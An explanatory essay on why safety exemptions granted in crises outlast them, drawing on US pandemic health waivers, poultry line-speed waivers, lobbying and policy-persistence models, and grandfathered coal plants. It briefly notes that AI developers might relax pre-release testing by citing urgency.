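# Why crisis-era safety exemptions persist once the crisis passes

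## What a crisis-era safety exemption is and how it ends

A safety exemption releases someone from a safety rule. Governments grant exemptions in wars, epidemics and shortages, when following the rule would delay something people badly need or when nobody can follow it. Companies and other organisations also grant exemptions from their own rules. People usually expect the rule to return once the emergency ends, and often it does. In other cases the exemption, or the practice it allowed, persists, and there are several competing explanations for why. The question also matters for artificial intelligence, because a developer may relax a safeguard, such as a test that a model must pass before release, by arguing that the matter is urgent.

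### Four forms of exemption

US agencies loosened many rules at once during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2021 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 of them what they had done. All but NASA, which does not regulate anyone, reported at least one "regulatory flexibility". GAO's *Agencies Increased Use of Some Regulatory Flexibilities* (2022) uses this term for an action that temporarily lightens the burden of a rule. Many of these actions did not concern safety. One, for example, let parents pick up school meals for their children. But GAO sorts flexibilities into four types that also fit safety rules, and the types differ in what happens to the rule.

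A waiver is a formal decision that a named party or class need not meet a rule that otherwise stays in force. For example, US nursing homes normally may not employ a nurse aide for more than four months unless the aide has completed state-approved training. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which oversees the public health insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes, waived that limit during the pandemic (CMS, 2023). The limit stayed in the regulations but did not apply to nursing homes while the waiver lasted.

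With enforcement discretion, an agency announces that it will not penalise certain breaches of a rule that is still in force. Because protective equipment might be scarce, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which polices workplace safety, let its area offices decide whether to cite employers who had broken certain rules on that equipment but had tried in good faith to comply. Such an employer is still breaking the rule, unlike a nursing home with a waiver.

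Delayed compliance keeps a requirement in place but extends its deadline. Hospitals must normally complete a patient's medical record at discharge so that the next clinician knows what has happened. CMS gave them more time during the crisis because the paperwork for so many patients would have kept clinicians away from the wards.

The remaining form is a changed standard, which makes conduct that used to breach the rule comply with it. For example, some services require "direct supervision" by a senior professional, which used to mean physical presence. CMS changed the definition to let the supervisor be available over live video instead.

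GAO found that 20 agencies used waivers or exemptions more than before the pandemic, 21 modified regulations more, 17 delayed more dates, and 15 made more changes to enforcement.

The form of an exemption affects what has to happen for the old rule to return. When a waiver ends, the existing rule applies again. A changed standard stays changed until someone changes it back, unless the new text includes a sunset, a date on which it ends if nobody renews it. In early 2023, the video-supervision definition had a sunset at the end of that year. The legal instrument also affects how quickly an exemption can end, at least procedurally. Twenty-two of the 24 agencies told GAO that they had relied more on guidance, which an agency can issue and revoke quickly and with little public involvement. Only six had made more use of the slower procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and takes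 comments before adopting it.

### The US health waivers of 2020, step by step

Most of CMS's pandemic waivers rested on section 1135 of the Social Security Act, the text of which appears in the Social Security Administration's *Authority to Waive Requirements During National Emergencies*. The section lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services suspend certain health care rules, but only during an "emergency period", when two declarations are in force at the same time. The president must have declared an emergency under either the National Emergencies Act or the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law, and the Secretary must have declared a public health emergency under a different statute.

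Secretary Alex Azar declared the public health emergency on January 31, 2020, but he could not use section 1135 until the president also declared an emergency. President Trump did so six weeks later, on March 13, with Proclamation 9994. The proclamation (Federal Register, 2020) cites 1,645 infections in 47 states and the threat of strain on hospitals, dates the national emergency from March 1, and authorises the Secretary to use section 1135 for as long as the public health emergency lasts. On the same day, CMS (2020) announced that it would activate its first waivers.

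The Secretary can waive only the requirements listed in Section 1135. These include the conditions that hospitals and nursing homes must meet to take part in the public insurance programmes, the requirement that doctors be licensed in the state where they practise (if they hold an equivalent licence elsewhere), and penalties for certain transfers of unstable emergency patients. The Secretary may modify deadlines but not waive them. Any waiver must serve the section's stated purpose of ensuring that patients can get enough care and that providers who act in good faith but cannot comply still get paid and escape sanctions. The Secretary must tell Congress at least two days beforehand which rules he means to relax, for whom, where and for how long.

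The list is closed, so only Congress can add to it. *Section 1135 Waivers and COVID-19* (2020), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, describes one addition. Medicare, the programme for older people, generally paid for remote consultations only if the patient went to an approved site. In 2020, Congress amended section 1135 so that the Secretary could waive this requirement and let patients call from home.

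CMS then granted "blanket" waivers, which applied automatically to every provider of a given type, and individual waivers, for which a provider had to apply and wait for an answer. Both kinds applied nationwide and were retroactive to March 1. Some lifted basic safety rules. A later memo to state inspectors, CMS's *Update to COVID-19 Emergency Declaration Blanket Waivers for Specific Providers* (2022), lists waivers of requirements for on-time fire inspections and preventive maintenance of machines at dialysis clinics, testing of medical equipment in nursing homes, and quarterly fire drills, which nursing homes could replace with a documented training session on the fire plan. Nursing home staff paid to help residents eat could start work after as little as one hour of training.

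On paper, all of this was designed to be temporary. A section 1135 waiver ends when either declaration ends, and otherwise after 60 days unless the Secretary extends it. A public health emergency expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it, and a national emergency expires on its anniversary unless the president continues it. Keeping the waivers in force therefore took repeated decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Effects of Terminating the Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) PHE and NEA Declarations* (2023) counts thirteen renewals of the health emergency and three of the national emergency.

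CMS ended some waivers early. In April 2022 it gave nursing homes and several other kinds of provider 30 days' notice that it would restore one group of rules and 60 days' notice for another. Hospitals kept their waivers. CMS inspectors had found weight loss, pressure ulcers, depression and abuse among nursing home residents, and the agency believed the waivers had contributed.

The remaining section 1135 waivers stayed in force after April 10, 2023, when President Biden signed a one-sentence resolution of Congress ending the national emergency. The resolution did not touch a separate presidential declaration under the Stafford Act, as the Illinois Health and Hospital Association's *End of National Emergency but Continuation of Public Health Emergency* (2023) explained. That declaration and the public health emergency together still made up the emergency period that the waivers required.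 The authority for the waivers ended when the health emergency expired on May 11, 2023, though nursing homes had until September 10 to get the aides they had already hired through their training.

### Lapse, renewal and conversion

An exemption can end in three ways, if "end" includes ceasing to be temporary.

An exemption can lapse, and then the old rule applies again. Many of the section 1135 waivers lapsed, including the one that let hospitals use nurse anaesthetists without a physician's supervision. CMS generally could not have made most of its standard blanket waivers permanent without legislation.

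An exemption can also get a new expiry date. In November 2020 CMS began to let approved hospitals treat some patients at home who would otherwise have taken up a ward bed. According to the law firm Nixon Peabody, a hospital could meet the requirement for round-the-clock nursing by giving the patient virtual access to a nurse or doctor at all hours, and could meet the hospital fire and building code by finding that the patient's home was safe. By January 2023 CMS had approved 260 hospitals. Congress then made the programme independent of the health emergency and extended it to the end of 2024. According to Baker Donelson's *Medicare Telehealth Waivers Extended for Several More Years*, the latest extension runs to September 30, 2030, almost ten years after the programme began.

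Conversion turns the exemption into a permanent rule, so nobody has to vote to renew it. The pandemic's best-known example is a payment rule more than a safety rule, but the law works in the same way. Congress kept extending most of Medicare's allowances for remote consultations, but made some of those for mental health care permanent. On January 30, 2026, a government shutdown left the temporary allowances without a renewal. Open Minds' *Bill To End Government Shutdown Extends Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities & Hospital At-Home* records that most of them expired, while those for behavioural health did not. Within days, Congress retroactively restored the expired allowances until the end of 2027.

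Neither of them counts as persistence unless the emergency is over, and it is hard to fix the date when that happens. The renewals of 2020 don't count, because the emergency was still under way. But CMS thought nursing homes were ready for their old rules in April 2022, a year before Congress ended the national emergency. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott renewed the state's COVID-19 disaster declaration in January 2023. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Federal and state unwinding of COVID-19 rules* (2023) quotes him as saying he meant to keep it until the legislature could ban local mask and vaccine mandates. Since a declaration can outlast the conditions that prompted it, the better measure is the specific condition that justified each exemption, such as full wards, missing respirators or a lack of places on training courses.

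### Persistence in law and persistence in practice

So far, "persistence" has meant that the exemption is still legally valid. An exemption can also persist in practice, when the rule returns on paper but people do not follow it or nobody checks whether they do.

Nixon Peabody's lawyers described how this happens among their clients. A provider builds a waiver into its daily operations and carries on after it expires, either because it hasn't heard that the waiver ended or because its staff no longer realise that their way of working depended on one. State law adds to the confusion because states had also relaxed their own licensing and facility rules, and restored them on different dates. Norton Rose Fulbright warned that the industry was paying less attention to the state dates than to the federal ones.

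Enforcement discretion can openly produce a similar gap. CMS's *Guidance for the Expiration of the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency (PHE)* (2025), first published in May 2023, covers a pandemic rule that nursing homes must tell residents' families about new infections. The rule was due to last until the end of 2024, but CMS announced that it would not expect homes to meet it. CMS was dropping an emergency duty rather than failing to restore an old one, but anyone who read only the regulations would still have been wrong about what nursing homes had to do.

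It is easy to check whether an exemption remains in law, because statutes and expiry dates are public. Finding out whether it continues in practice requires inspection, and agencies did not always look closely even while the exemptions were in force. GAO found that CMS had done little to oversee the effects of the temporary changes it approved to Medicaid home care. Officials at other agencies told GAO that they had no plans to assess some exemptions because they were temporary. If one of those exemptions persists anyway, there may be no record of its effects.

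### What an explanation has to show

If a rule was relaxed during a crisis in 2020 and is still relaxed today, the dates alone do not establish that the crisis is the reason. An explanation of persistence has to show that without the crisis, nobody would have adopted the exemption by now.

A practice that looks like a leftover pandemic exemption can rest on an older rule. CMS's pandemic waiver of the requirement that physicians supervise nurse anaesthetists ended in May 2023. But under a rule from November 2001, any state's governor can ask CMS to exempt the state's hospitals from that requirement, after consulting the state boards of medicine and nursing. Nurse anaesthetists working unsupervised in 2024 might therefore seem to be doing so because of the pandemic, when their state had opted out fifteen years earlier. A governor might also have opted out in 2023 because hospitals had grown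 used to the waiver, in which case the pandemic exemption would have persisted under an older legal authority. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing the state's history. Remote consultations under Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, raise the same problem, since many states offered them long before 2020.

Changes that were already planned before the crisis are even harder to classify. If a regulator had already drafted the looser rule in 2019, the crisis may explain why the change came in 2020 rather than 2022, but not why it was made at all. Similar changes at about the same time in places the emergency spared also count against a crisis explanation. If the regulator had refused the same request shortly before the emergency began, that is good evidence that the crisis led to the change.

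The rival explanations are these. They can be true together, and some of them concern the law more than the practice.

- Beneficiaries, meaning those who gain money, speed or freedom from the relaxed rule, lobby to keep it.
- Firms make investments under the relaxed rule that they could not recover if the old one returned, which raises the cost of going back.
- Agencies like having the discretion to waive rules and are slow to give it up, a relative of the economic historian Robert Higgs's "ratchet", in which governments keep part of the power they gain in a crisis.
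- People take a stretch of operation without accidents as proof that the rule was unnecessary.
- Officials, staff and the public forget the old standard or stop paying attention to it.
- Inspectors leave and their routines decay while the rule is suspended, so that the agency can no longer check compliance when the rule returns.
- Under competition, no firm or country wants to be the first to take the old burden back on.
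- Against all of these stands the view that most exemptions lapse as promised, and that the ones which last mostly deserve to, because the crisis revealed that the old rule was not worth its cost.

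## Beneficiaries who lobby to keep the exemption

People who gain from a relaxed rule can succeed in defending it even though those who bear the extra risk, and so have a reason to oppose it, often far outnumber them. The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a campaign succeeds, everyone on that side benefits, including those who did nothing, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. In a small group with large stakes, one member may still gain enough to pay for the whole campaign alone, but nobody does in a large group with small stakes. Such a group usually stays unorganised unless a body that already exists for other reasons, such as a union, can campaign on its behalf.

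George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Politicians need votes and money, which an industry can supply, while most voters have little reason to learn about a rule that costs them little. Stigler concluded that industries generally get regulation that suits them. One of his tests used the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier loads if they had many farm trucks, or if their railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks.

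Companies that benefit from an exemption can have a much stronger incentive to lobby than the customers it harms, even when the customers lose more in total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relaxed safety rule is worth $5 million a year to each of 20 plants and costs each of 50 million customers $3 a year in extra illness. The plants gain $100 million and the customers lose $150 million, so on these figures the old rule should return. Now suppose a $1 million campaign would raise the chance of keeping the exemption from 40% to 80%. That increase is worth $2 million to a single plant (40% of $5 million), so the plant would pay for the campaign even if the other 19 gave nothing. A customer with the same influence would gain only $1.20, and one customer's letter has almost no influence. Ten cents from every customer would raise $5 million, but nobody has a cheap way to collect it.

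The $3 is also an average. Most customers would lose nothing and a few would become seriously ill. Nobody knows beforehand who will fall ill, and those who do may never connect their illness with the rule.

An expiry date helps the customers, because the old rule returns if nobody acts. But it also lets the plants know exactly when to campaign, and only they are in a position to do so. Such campaigns can still fail. Large US banks wanted to keep a pandemic exclusion from a leverage rule, but regulators let it expire in March 2021.

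### Why firms that lobby go on lobbying

Lobbying by beneficiaries does not by itself explain why an emergency should make a difference, because firms that want a looser rule could have lobbied for it earlier. The economists Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris also object that lobbying alone does not explain persistence. One possible answer is that lobbying costs a lot to start and less to continue. If an emergency prompts firms to start, they may continue after it ends.

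William Kerr, William Lincoln and Prachi Mishra looked for such start-up costs in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (2014), using records of more than 3,000 publicly traded US firms from 1998 to 2006. Only about 10% of the firms lobbied in a given year, mostly large ones. A firm that lobbied one year had a 92% chance of lobbying the next. Having lobbied the year before made a firm more likely to lobby even after the economists allowed for lasting differences between firms, such as large firms always having something to lobby about. One would expect this if a firm has to pay once to find lobbyists, learn the procedures and make contacts.

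They then looked at what firms did when a law expired. H-1B visas let US employers hire foreign graduates for skilled jobs, up to an annual cap. Congress had temporarily raised the cap to 195,000, and in October 2003 it fell back to 65,000. If lobbying were cheap to start, many firms that relied on these visas should have taken it up. But most of the firms that began to lobby on immigration already lobbied on other issues. Among firms that already lobbied, the decision to take up immigration depended on how much they needed the visas, not on how much they had lobbied before.

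Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra's results suggest that a crisis exemption will rarely turn its beneficiaries into lobbyists, though they did not study emergencies. An exemption is more likely to last if its beneficiaries already had lobbyists. Even then, it may lapse, as the higher visa cap did although some of the largest US technology firms wanted it.

### Chicken lines at 140 and 175 birds a minute

The US poultry industry already had lobbyists and has sought faster slaughter lines for many years. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), sets the speed limit. By law, a government inspector must examine every carcass, so the limit depended on how fast inspectors could work. Under one older system, four inspectors each examined 35 birds a minute, for a total of 140. FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Rates for Young Chicken and Turkey Establishments*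 (2026) describes a pilot project that the agency set up in 1997, which included 20 chicken plants. Company staff sorted and trimmed the birds, and a government inspector checked them at the end of the line. FSIS found that its inspectors could do this at up to 175 birds a minute.

In January 2012 FSIS proposed offering a similar system to all chicken plants, with a limit of 175. The final rule of August 2014 kept the limit at 140, but waivers let the 20 pilot plants keep running at up to 175. FSIS said it first wanted to see how other plants coped with the new system. IUF's *No increase in line speeds in USDA Poultry Modernization Rule*, from an international federation of food workers' unions, attributes the decision to keep the limit at 140 to lobbying by unions, food safety groups and civil rights organisations that opposed the increase. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights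 group that took part in the campaign, also mentioned pressure from members of Congress (SPLC, *New federal poultry rule leaves processing lines unchanged*, 2014).

The workers differ from 50 million people who each lose $3, because an injured hand is a large loss to one person and the United Food and Commercial Workers (UFCW) already had members, staff and dues. The customers, who might face more contaminated meat, are closer to Olson's large unorganised group.

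The industry's trade body, the National Chicken Council, tried again in September 2017. It petitioned FSIS for a new waiver system that would let plants run at any speed at which they could control their process. FSIS denied the petition in January 2018 because it already had procedures for granting waivers. But in the same reply it gave the council much of what it wanted, saying it would now consider requests from other plants to run at up to 175 birds per minute.

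FSIS could waive a rule "for limited periods" to allow experiments. To qualify, a plant needed a year under the new inspection system, acceptable *Salmonella* results, a clean recent record and evidence that its faster equipment would not make food less safe. The plant then had to run at least one line above 140 birds per minute, because FSIS wanted data on faster lines. None of the criteria concerned injuries to workers. FSIS granted 53 waivers between October 2018 and April 2020 (Harris-Adamson, Harrison et al., 2025, *Poultry Processing Line Speed Evaluation Study*).

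FSIS stopped taking requests on March 20, 2020, saying it would soon have enough plants to judge whether to change the rule. In April it answered the remaining requests. An analysis it had commissioned, covering 97 plants in 2018 and 2019, later found no significant increase in *Salmonella* at the plants with waivers.

The UFCW sued in July 2020, arguing that FSIS had acted arbitrarily by ignoring workers' safety and had skipped the public comment that a rule change requires. In January 2022 the court sent the waivers back to FSIS for review, at the agency's request. FSIS then made the waivers conditional on plants reporting worker safety data each month for an outside study. It granted the modified waivers to 49 of 50 plants in March 2023, which let them keep their line speeds. The case ended a month later.

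### The 2025 worker study

FSIS hired researchers at the University of California, San Francisco. They could not compare workers' injuries before and after the speed-up, because FSIS had never required plants to record how much strain the work involved at the old speed. The plants also could not switch between speeds for the study. So the researchers compared plants at six companies, each with one plant running near 140 birds per minute and another near 175, though one plant later dropped out. Between November 2023 and April 2024 they enrolled and surveyed 1,047 workers at the remaining 11 plants. They also interviewed roughly half of the workers about their medical care, filmed many at work and measured the forearm muscle activity of some.

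The main measure was a worker's peak hand force divided by the maximum that a professional guideline allows for hands moving at that rate. The researchers treated any score above 1 as an unacceptable risk of disorders such as carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve in the wrist. In earlier research on 4,321 manufacturing workers, the risk of that syndrome was twice as high for those who scored above 1 as for the least exposed.

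Harris-Adamson and colleagues found that 81% of the poultry workers had a risk score above 1. The piece rate, the number of birds or parts that each worker handled per minute, predicted the score. The share of workers scoring above 1 did not depend on the speed of the plant's evisceration line, where machines remove the birds' organs. Pain was also about equally common at the slowest and fastest plants, where 48% and 47% of workers reported moderate to severe pain in their hands, arms or shoulders during the past year.

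A plant can speed up its evisceration line without raising the piece rate if it adds workers further along or divides the birds among more lines. The faster plants had done this for some jobs, such as hanging birds on shackles. For others, including breast and shoulder cutting, they had added too few workers to match the piece rate at slower plants. The study therefore supports the claim that faster lines need not hurt workers if plants add enough staff. It cannot show what would happen if every plant could speed up without being required to hire.

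The comparison also had limited power to detect harm. Its results are compatible with the odds of hand and arm pain at the fastest plants being anywhere from 60% lower to 40% higher than at the slowest. Workers who had already left because of pain were not included, and there may have been many of them, since annual turnover averaged 86% in 2023 at the seven plants that supplied figures.

High turnover also makes workers harder to organise, because someone who expects to leave within a year has little reason to campaign about the line. The UFCW represented workers at only six of the 12 plants that the researchers first selected.

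Injury records offer weak evidence against the study's finding. *Poultry slaughter establishment injury rates in the US* (California Department of Public Health, 2026), three of whose authors had worked on the 2025 study, compares 44 plants that received waivers with 91 that did not. The plants with waivers reported more injuries per worker in every year from 2017 to 2023. The gap already existed in 2017, before the new waivers, so something other than speed may explain it. However, 18 of the original pilot plants also received new waivers, so some of the 44 may already have been running fast in 2017. Differences in how carefully plants record injuries could also contribute to the gap.

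### The attempt to make 175 permanent

The National Chicken Council and the Department of Labor used the same study to support different policies. The council's *Independent Study Finds No Correlation* emphasises that line speed did not affect the risk to workers and that adequate staffing offset higher piece rates. In the department's *Statement from Acting Labor Secretary on USDA study’s worker safety data* (2025), Julie Su stressed that injuries were too common and often went unreported.

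On March 17, 2025, two months into the second Trump administration, USDA extended the waivers and announced that it would write a rule to make the higher speeds permanent. It also stopped requiring plants to submit worker safety data, which it called redundant. The waivers now last until the rulemaking ends instead of expiring on a fixed date. Pork plants got an extension as well. The president of the pork producers' trade group said some producers might otherwise have lost nearly $10 more per pig, according to DTN's *USDA Allows Faster Processing Speeds* (2025).

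FSIS published the proposed poultry rule on February 19, 2026. It would let every chicken plant under the new inspection system run at up to 175 birds per minute, without the conditions attached to the waivers. Plants would also no longer have to attest each year that they monitor their staff for work-related conditions. In its middle scenario, FSIS expects 58 plants to speed up and estimates a net benefit of $184 million a year. That is about $3 million a year per plant if the plants keep all of it, though some might reach customers as lower prices.

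USDA argues that years of test results show faster plants can control contamination, and that inspectors could still slow a line that got out of control. FSIS now maintains that it has no power to regulate the safety of plant workers, and that this is the job of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). But in 2015 OSHA turned down a petition for a rule on work speeds, partly because it lacked the resources. OSHA sets no line speed, though it can still act against a plant that exposes workers to a recognised serious hazard.

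The industry adds that evisceration is almost entirely automated and that competitors abroad run faster. The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, reports speeds above 200 birds a minute on the same equipment in countries including Canada, Germany and Brazil. In *USDA Announces Plans for New Rulemaking for Chicken Processing Line Speeds*, the National Chicken Council also complained of uncertainty for companies that had waivers and a competitive disadvantage for those that did not. Exempting some firms can therefore give their rivals a reason to lobby for the exemption too.

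Opponents answer that the work is already too dangerous. The Johns Hopkins Center for a Livable Future (2026) cited research in which line workers knew that sharpening their knives or changing their posture might prevent injuries, but felt the line moved too fast to do either. It also warned of serious consequences for food safety. Consumer and food safety organisations opposed the rule in the Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026).

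The comment period closed on April 20, 2026. As of July 9 there was still no final rule, and the National Chicken Council's *OIRA releases 2026 regulatory plan and unified agenda* (2026) described publication of the rule as the next milestone.

### How much the pandemic had to do with it

Most of this history would probably have happened without the pandemic, though the pandemic may have made FSIS readier to approve the last batch of waivers. FSIS answered those last requests in April 2020, a month after the president declared a national emergency, but plants had submitted all of them between August 8, 2019 and February 21, 2020. The council had petitioned in 2017, and FSIS had itself proposed 175 birds per minute in 2012. FSIS granted the waivers under a power to allow experiments, not an emergency power. The case is therefore weak evidence that crisis measures persist.

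The poultry case is better evidence that beneficiaries keep lobbying than that their lobbying works, since its effect is uncertain. FSIS favoured a limit of 175 birds per minute five years before the council's petition, and its own *Salmonella* data gave it a reason to. Elections also mattered. The Biden administration dropped an earlier proposal for a general limit of 175, according to *New Biden USDA dumps Trump poultry processing line speed-up* in the pro-union People's World. In January 2025, the worker study was released and a new administration took office within two weeks of each other, so the timing cannot show which of them influenced USDA.

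Lobbying does at least keep a proposal alive until a sympathetic government arrives. In *USDA FSIS Line Speed Rules will Improve Affordability of Pork and Poultry* (2026), the Meat Institute says the industry has supported changes to line speed rules through four administrations. The waivers made waiting easier, since the plants that held them produced a third of the country's young chickens in 2024. The Biden administration abandoned the general rule but kept the waivers, with added conditions, until its last week in office.

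## Investments that only pay while the rule stays relaxed

Firms could have lobbied for an exemption before the emergency, so lobbying alone does not explain why the exemption outlasts it. The start-up costs of lobbying may be part of the explanation. *Policy Persistence* (Coate and Morris, 1995) offers a different explanation, which holds even if lobbying never gets easier.

In their account, firms react to a new policy by spending money to take advantage of it. They build, retool or move, and they cannot recover the money if the policy ends. A firm that has made such an investment has more to lose from the policy's end than it had to gain from its introduction, so it will pay more to keep the policy than it would have paid to get it.

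### The two-period model

The model has one firm, two periods and two sectors, A and B. For a safety exemption, A could be production that follows the old rule, and B production that earns more than A only while the rule is relaxed. In an invented example, the firm earns 10 per period in A. In B it earns 14 with the exemption and 5 without it. Each switch between sectors costs the firm *s* = 3. While the firm produces in B under the exemption, the public bears a cost *C* of 12 per period, which is more than the 9 the exemption adds to profits in B, so the exemption makes society poorer on balance.

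At the start of the second period, a policy-maker decides whether the exemption will apply. He cares about his own income and about society's total wealth, which is the firm's profit minus the public's cost. He will give up γ (gamma) units of social wealth for 1 unit of his own, and here γ is 2. Only the firm can offer him a contribution, because Coate and Morris assume, as Olson did, that each citizen loses too little to organise.

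Suppose the firm is still in A when the policy-maker decides whether to grant the exemption. With the exemption, the firm would move to B and earn 14 − 3 = 11 instead of 10, so it would pay at most 1 for it. But the public would bear a cost of 12, and society's wealth would fall from 10 to −1. The policy-maker would need 5.5 to make up for that loss of 11, which is more than the firm will pay, so he does not grant the exemption.

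Now suppose the firm is already in B. It earns 14 with the exemption. Without it, the firm would move back to A and earn 10 − 3 = 7, so it would pay up to 7 to keep the exemption. Society's wealth is 14 − 12 = 2 with the exemption and 7 without it. The loss is 5, and the policy-maker needs only 2.5 to keep the exemption, so the firm pays and the exemption stays.

| | Firm still in A | Firm already in B |
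|---|---|---|
| *s* = 3: most the firm would pay | 1 | 7 |
| *s* = 3: least the policy-maker would accept | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| *s* = 0: most the firm would pay | 4 | 4 |
| *s* = 0: least the policy-maker would accept | 4 | 4 |

The firm in B would pay 6 more than the firm in A, twice the switching cost, because it has already paid 3 to get there and would have to pay another 3 to leave. The policy-maker's price also falls, because ending the exemption now wastes the cost of moving back. Let *D* be the exemption's cost to society before any switching costs (here 12 − 4 = 8). The policy-maker needs (*D* + *s*)/γ if the firm is in A and (*D* − *s*)/γ if it is in B.

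If moving is free, the two columns are identical, so it makes no difference whether the exemption existed before. With these numbers, the policy-maker is then indifferent between granting it and refusing it. A slightly greedier policy-maker would grant it, and a slightly more public-spirited one would refuse it.

The firm moves to B because of the exemption. A firm that starts in A and looks ahead earns 20 over the two periods if it stays. If the exemption applies in the first period, moving to B earns 14 − 3 + 14 − 2.5 = 22.5, after the contribution the firm will have to pay. If the exemption doesn't apply then, moving earns only 13.5. So the firm moves only if the exemption already exists, and without that move the exemption would not survive.

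### What an emergency adds

In Coate and Morris's model, the public can gain temporarily from having the firm in B, as it might if B made something scarce in an emergency. Suppose this gain is worth 15 in the first period and nothing afterwards. The exemption is worth 2.5 to the firm over both periods (22.5 − 20). The policy-maker in office in the first period would want at least 7 to introduce it without the emergency, but wants no more than 2 with it. The emergency gets the exemption introduced, and the firm's investment keeps it in place. The public gains 3 during the emergency and loses 12 afterwards.

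An expiry date would prevent this only if the firm believed it would be enforced. If the firm was sure of losing the exemption after one period, moving would earn it 14 in B and then 10 back in A, minus 3 for each move, for a total of 18. It would stay in A and earn 20 instead. The government would then not get the extra production it wanted for the emergency, unless it paid part of the cost of moving. Without that payment, on these numbers, an exemption that gets the firm to move during the emergency will also last beyond it.

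If profits were higher or moving cost less, a firm would come to B for a single period, and a temporary exemption could leave everyone better off. Politicians may still refuse to grant one if they expect their successors to keep it. Coate and Morris call this refusal a "political failure".

The result depends on who can lobby and on what the policy-maker wants. If the public could organise, it could outbid the firm. Voters might also react to the first exemption by electing someone harder to influence. If many firms benefit, each may leave the contribution to the others, and the exemption may lapse even though it is worth more to them as a group than the contribution needed to keep it. A policy-maker who cares only about social wealth never keeps the exemption, and one who cares only about his own income always grants it. Investment makes a difference only between these extremes, which in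 the example means a γ between 1 and 11.

Coate and Morris predict that policies last longer where firms have sunk more money into taking advantage of them. Firms don't have to invest in anything to skip a fire drill, so a waiver of fire drills should lapse with little resistance. An exemption should be harder to end if firms have made lasting investments that depend on it, such as a faster poultry line or a business that runs on an AI system.

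Investment can also protect the stricter policy. Coate and Morris consider a lender, such as the World Bank, that pays a government to drop a wasteful subsidy temporarily. Once firms have left the subsidised sector, they may no longer find it worth lobbying for the subsidy's return. Similarly, firms that have already bought the equipment a safety rule requires have less to gain from an exemption.

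### Path dependence and its critics

Coate and Morris's model is an example of path dependence, the idea that past outcomes influence later ones. The economic historian Paul David made the idea famous in 1985 with the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept a better layout from replacing it. In 1989 the economist Brian Arthur modelled competing technologies that each become more attractive as more people adopt them, so small early accidents can decide which one takes over. The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in 2000 that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets, partly because competition removes fewer bad arrangements and because laws are deliberately hard to change.

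Critics say path dependence is easy to claim after the fact, because almost anything that has lasted a long time can look locked in, even if it lasted because it still works best. In 1990, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis reexamined the typing tests comparing QWERTY with the Dvorak keyboard and found little good evidence that Dvorak was faster. If it was not, people may have kept QWERTY because they had no good reason to switch.

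During the 20th century, counties close to the Illinois coal basin relied more on coal for their electricity than counties 200 to 250 miles away, and the gap widened. Early coal plants may have led to later ones, or the nearby counties may have had some lasting feature that favoured coal. These possibilities are hard to separate, so Meng (2016), in *Estimating Path Dependence in Energy Transitions*, looked for a change that had nothing to do with the counties themselves. Early in the century, mining machines opened up deep seams that miners could not reach by hand, which altered how far coal had to travel to each county.

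Where the change made coal harder to get, coal use kept falling relative to other fuels for up to 100 years. It fell especially sharply about 20 and 70 years after the change, when utilities would have been replacing their power plants. This timing is much better evidence of path dependence than the widening gap alone.

Meng's simulations also suggest that a short disturbance rarely causes a permanent switch. A rise in the relative price of coal like the recent one caused by cheap shale gas would have to last at least five decades to have a better than even chance of moving a typical county off coal permanently. A rise lasting one decade would have to be six times as large. Meng studied fuel prices, not safety rules, but most emergencies last much less than a decade, so an exemption may often end before many firms have had reason to rebuild around it.

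### Coal plants that outlived their expected retirement

Older coal plants in the United States are the best-measured case of investment that depended on an exemption. Congress wrote this exemption into the laws that created the pollution limits, rather than granting it in response to a crisis. The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to federal sulphur dioxide limits for new coal boilers. Amendments in 1977 added a stricter permit process, New Source Review, which in effect forced large new boilers to have scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur from exhaust gas. Existing boilers were exempt unless their owners modified them in ways that raised emissions. According to *What's Old Is New* (Hsu, 2006), supporters of the exemption argued that a government should not change the rules for plants already built, and that it was more efficient to install pollution controls during construction than to add them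 later.

Congress expected the exemption to phase out as old plants closed, and lawmakers thought a coal plant lasted about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted that most of the 200 plants then more than 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. Yet *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that over 40% of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018.

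GAO's *Air Emissions and Electricity Generation at U.S. Power Plants* (2012) counted 1,485 generating units from 1978 or earlier that still burned fossil fuels in 2010. They supplied 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels but emitted 75% of the sulphur dioxide. Per megawatt-hour, they emitted 3.6 times as much sulphur dioxide and 2.1 times as much nitrogen oxides as newer units. The exemption explains only part of the difference, because the older units ran mostly on coal while many newer ones burned gas, which contains far less sulphur. But even among coal units, only 26% of the older ones had sulphur controls, compared with 63% of the newer ones.

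The exemption could have extended the plants' lives in two ways. It spared their owners the cost of a scrubber, which the Environmental Protection Agency put at $269 million to $329 million for a typical 700-megawatt coal unit, according to GAO. It also protected them from competition, since anyone building a new coal plant had to pay for a scrubber. Court documents show that by the late 1980s, some of the utility Duke Energy's exempt plants had deteriorated so badly that they were often or always out of service. An owner would normally have scrapped them, but between 1988 and 2000 Duke replaced or redesigned parts of the boilers, at several times the original cost of the whole generating unit.

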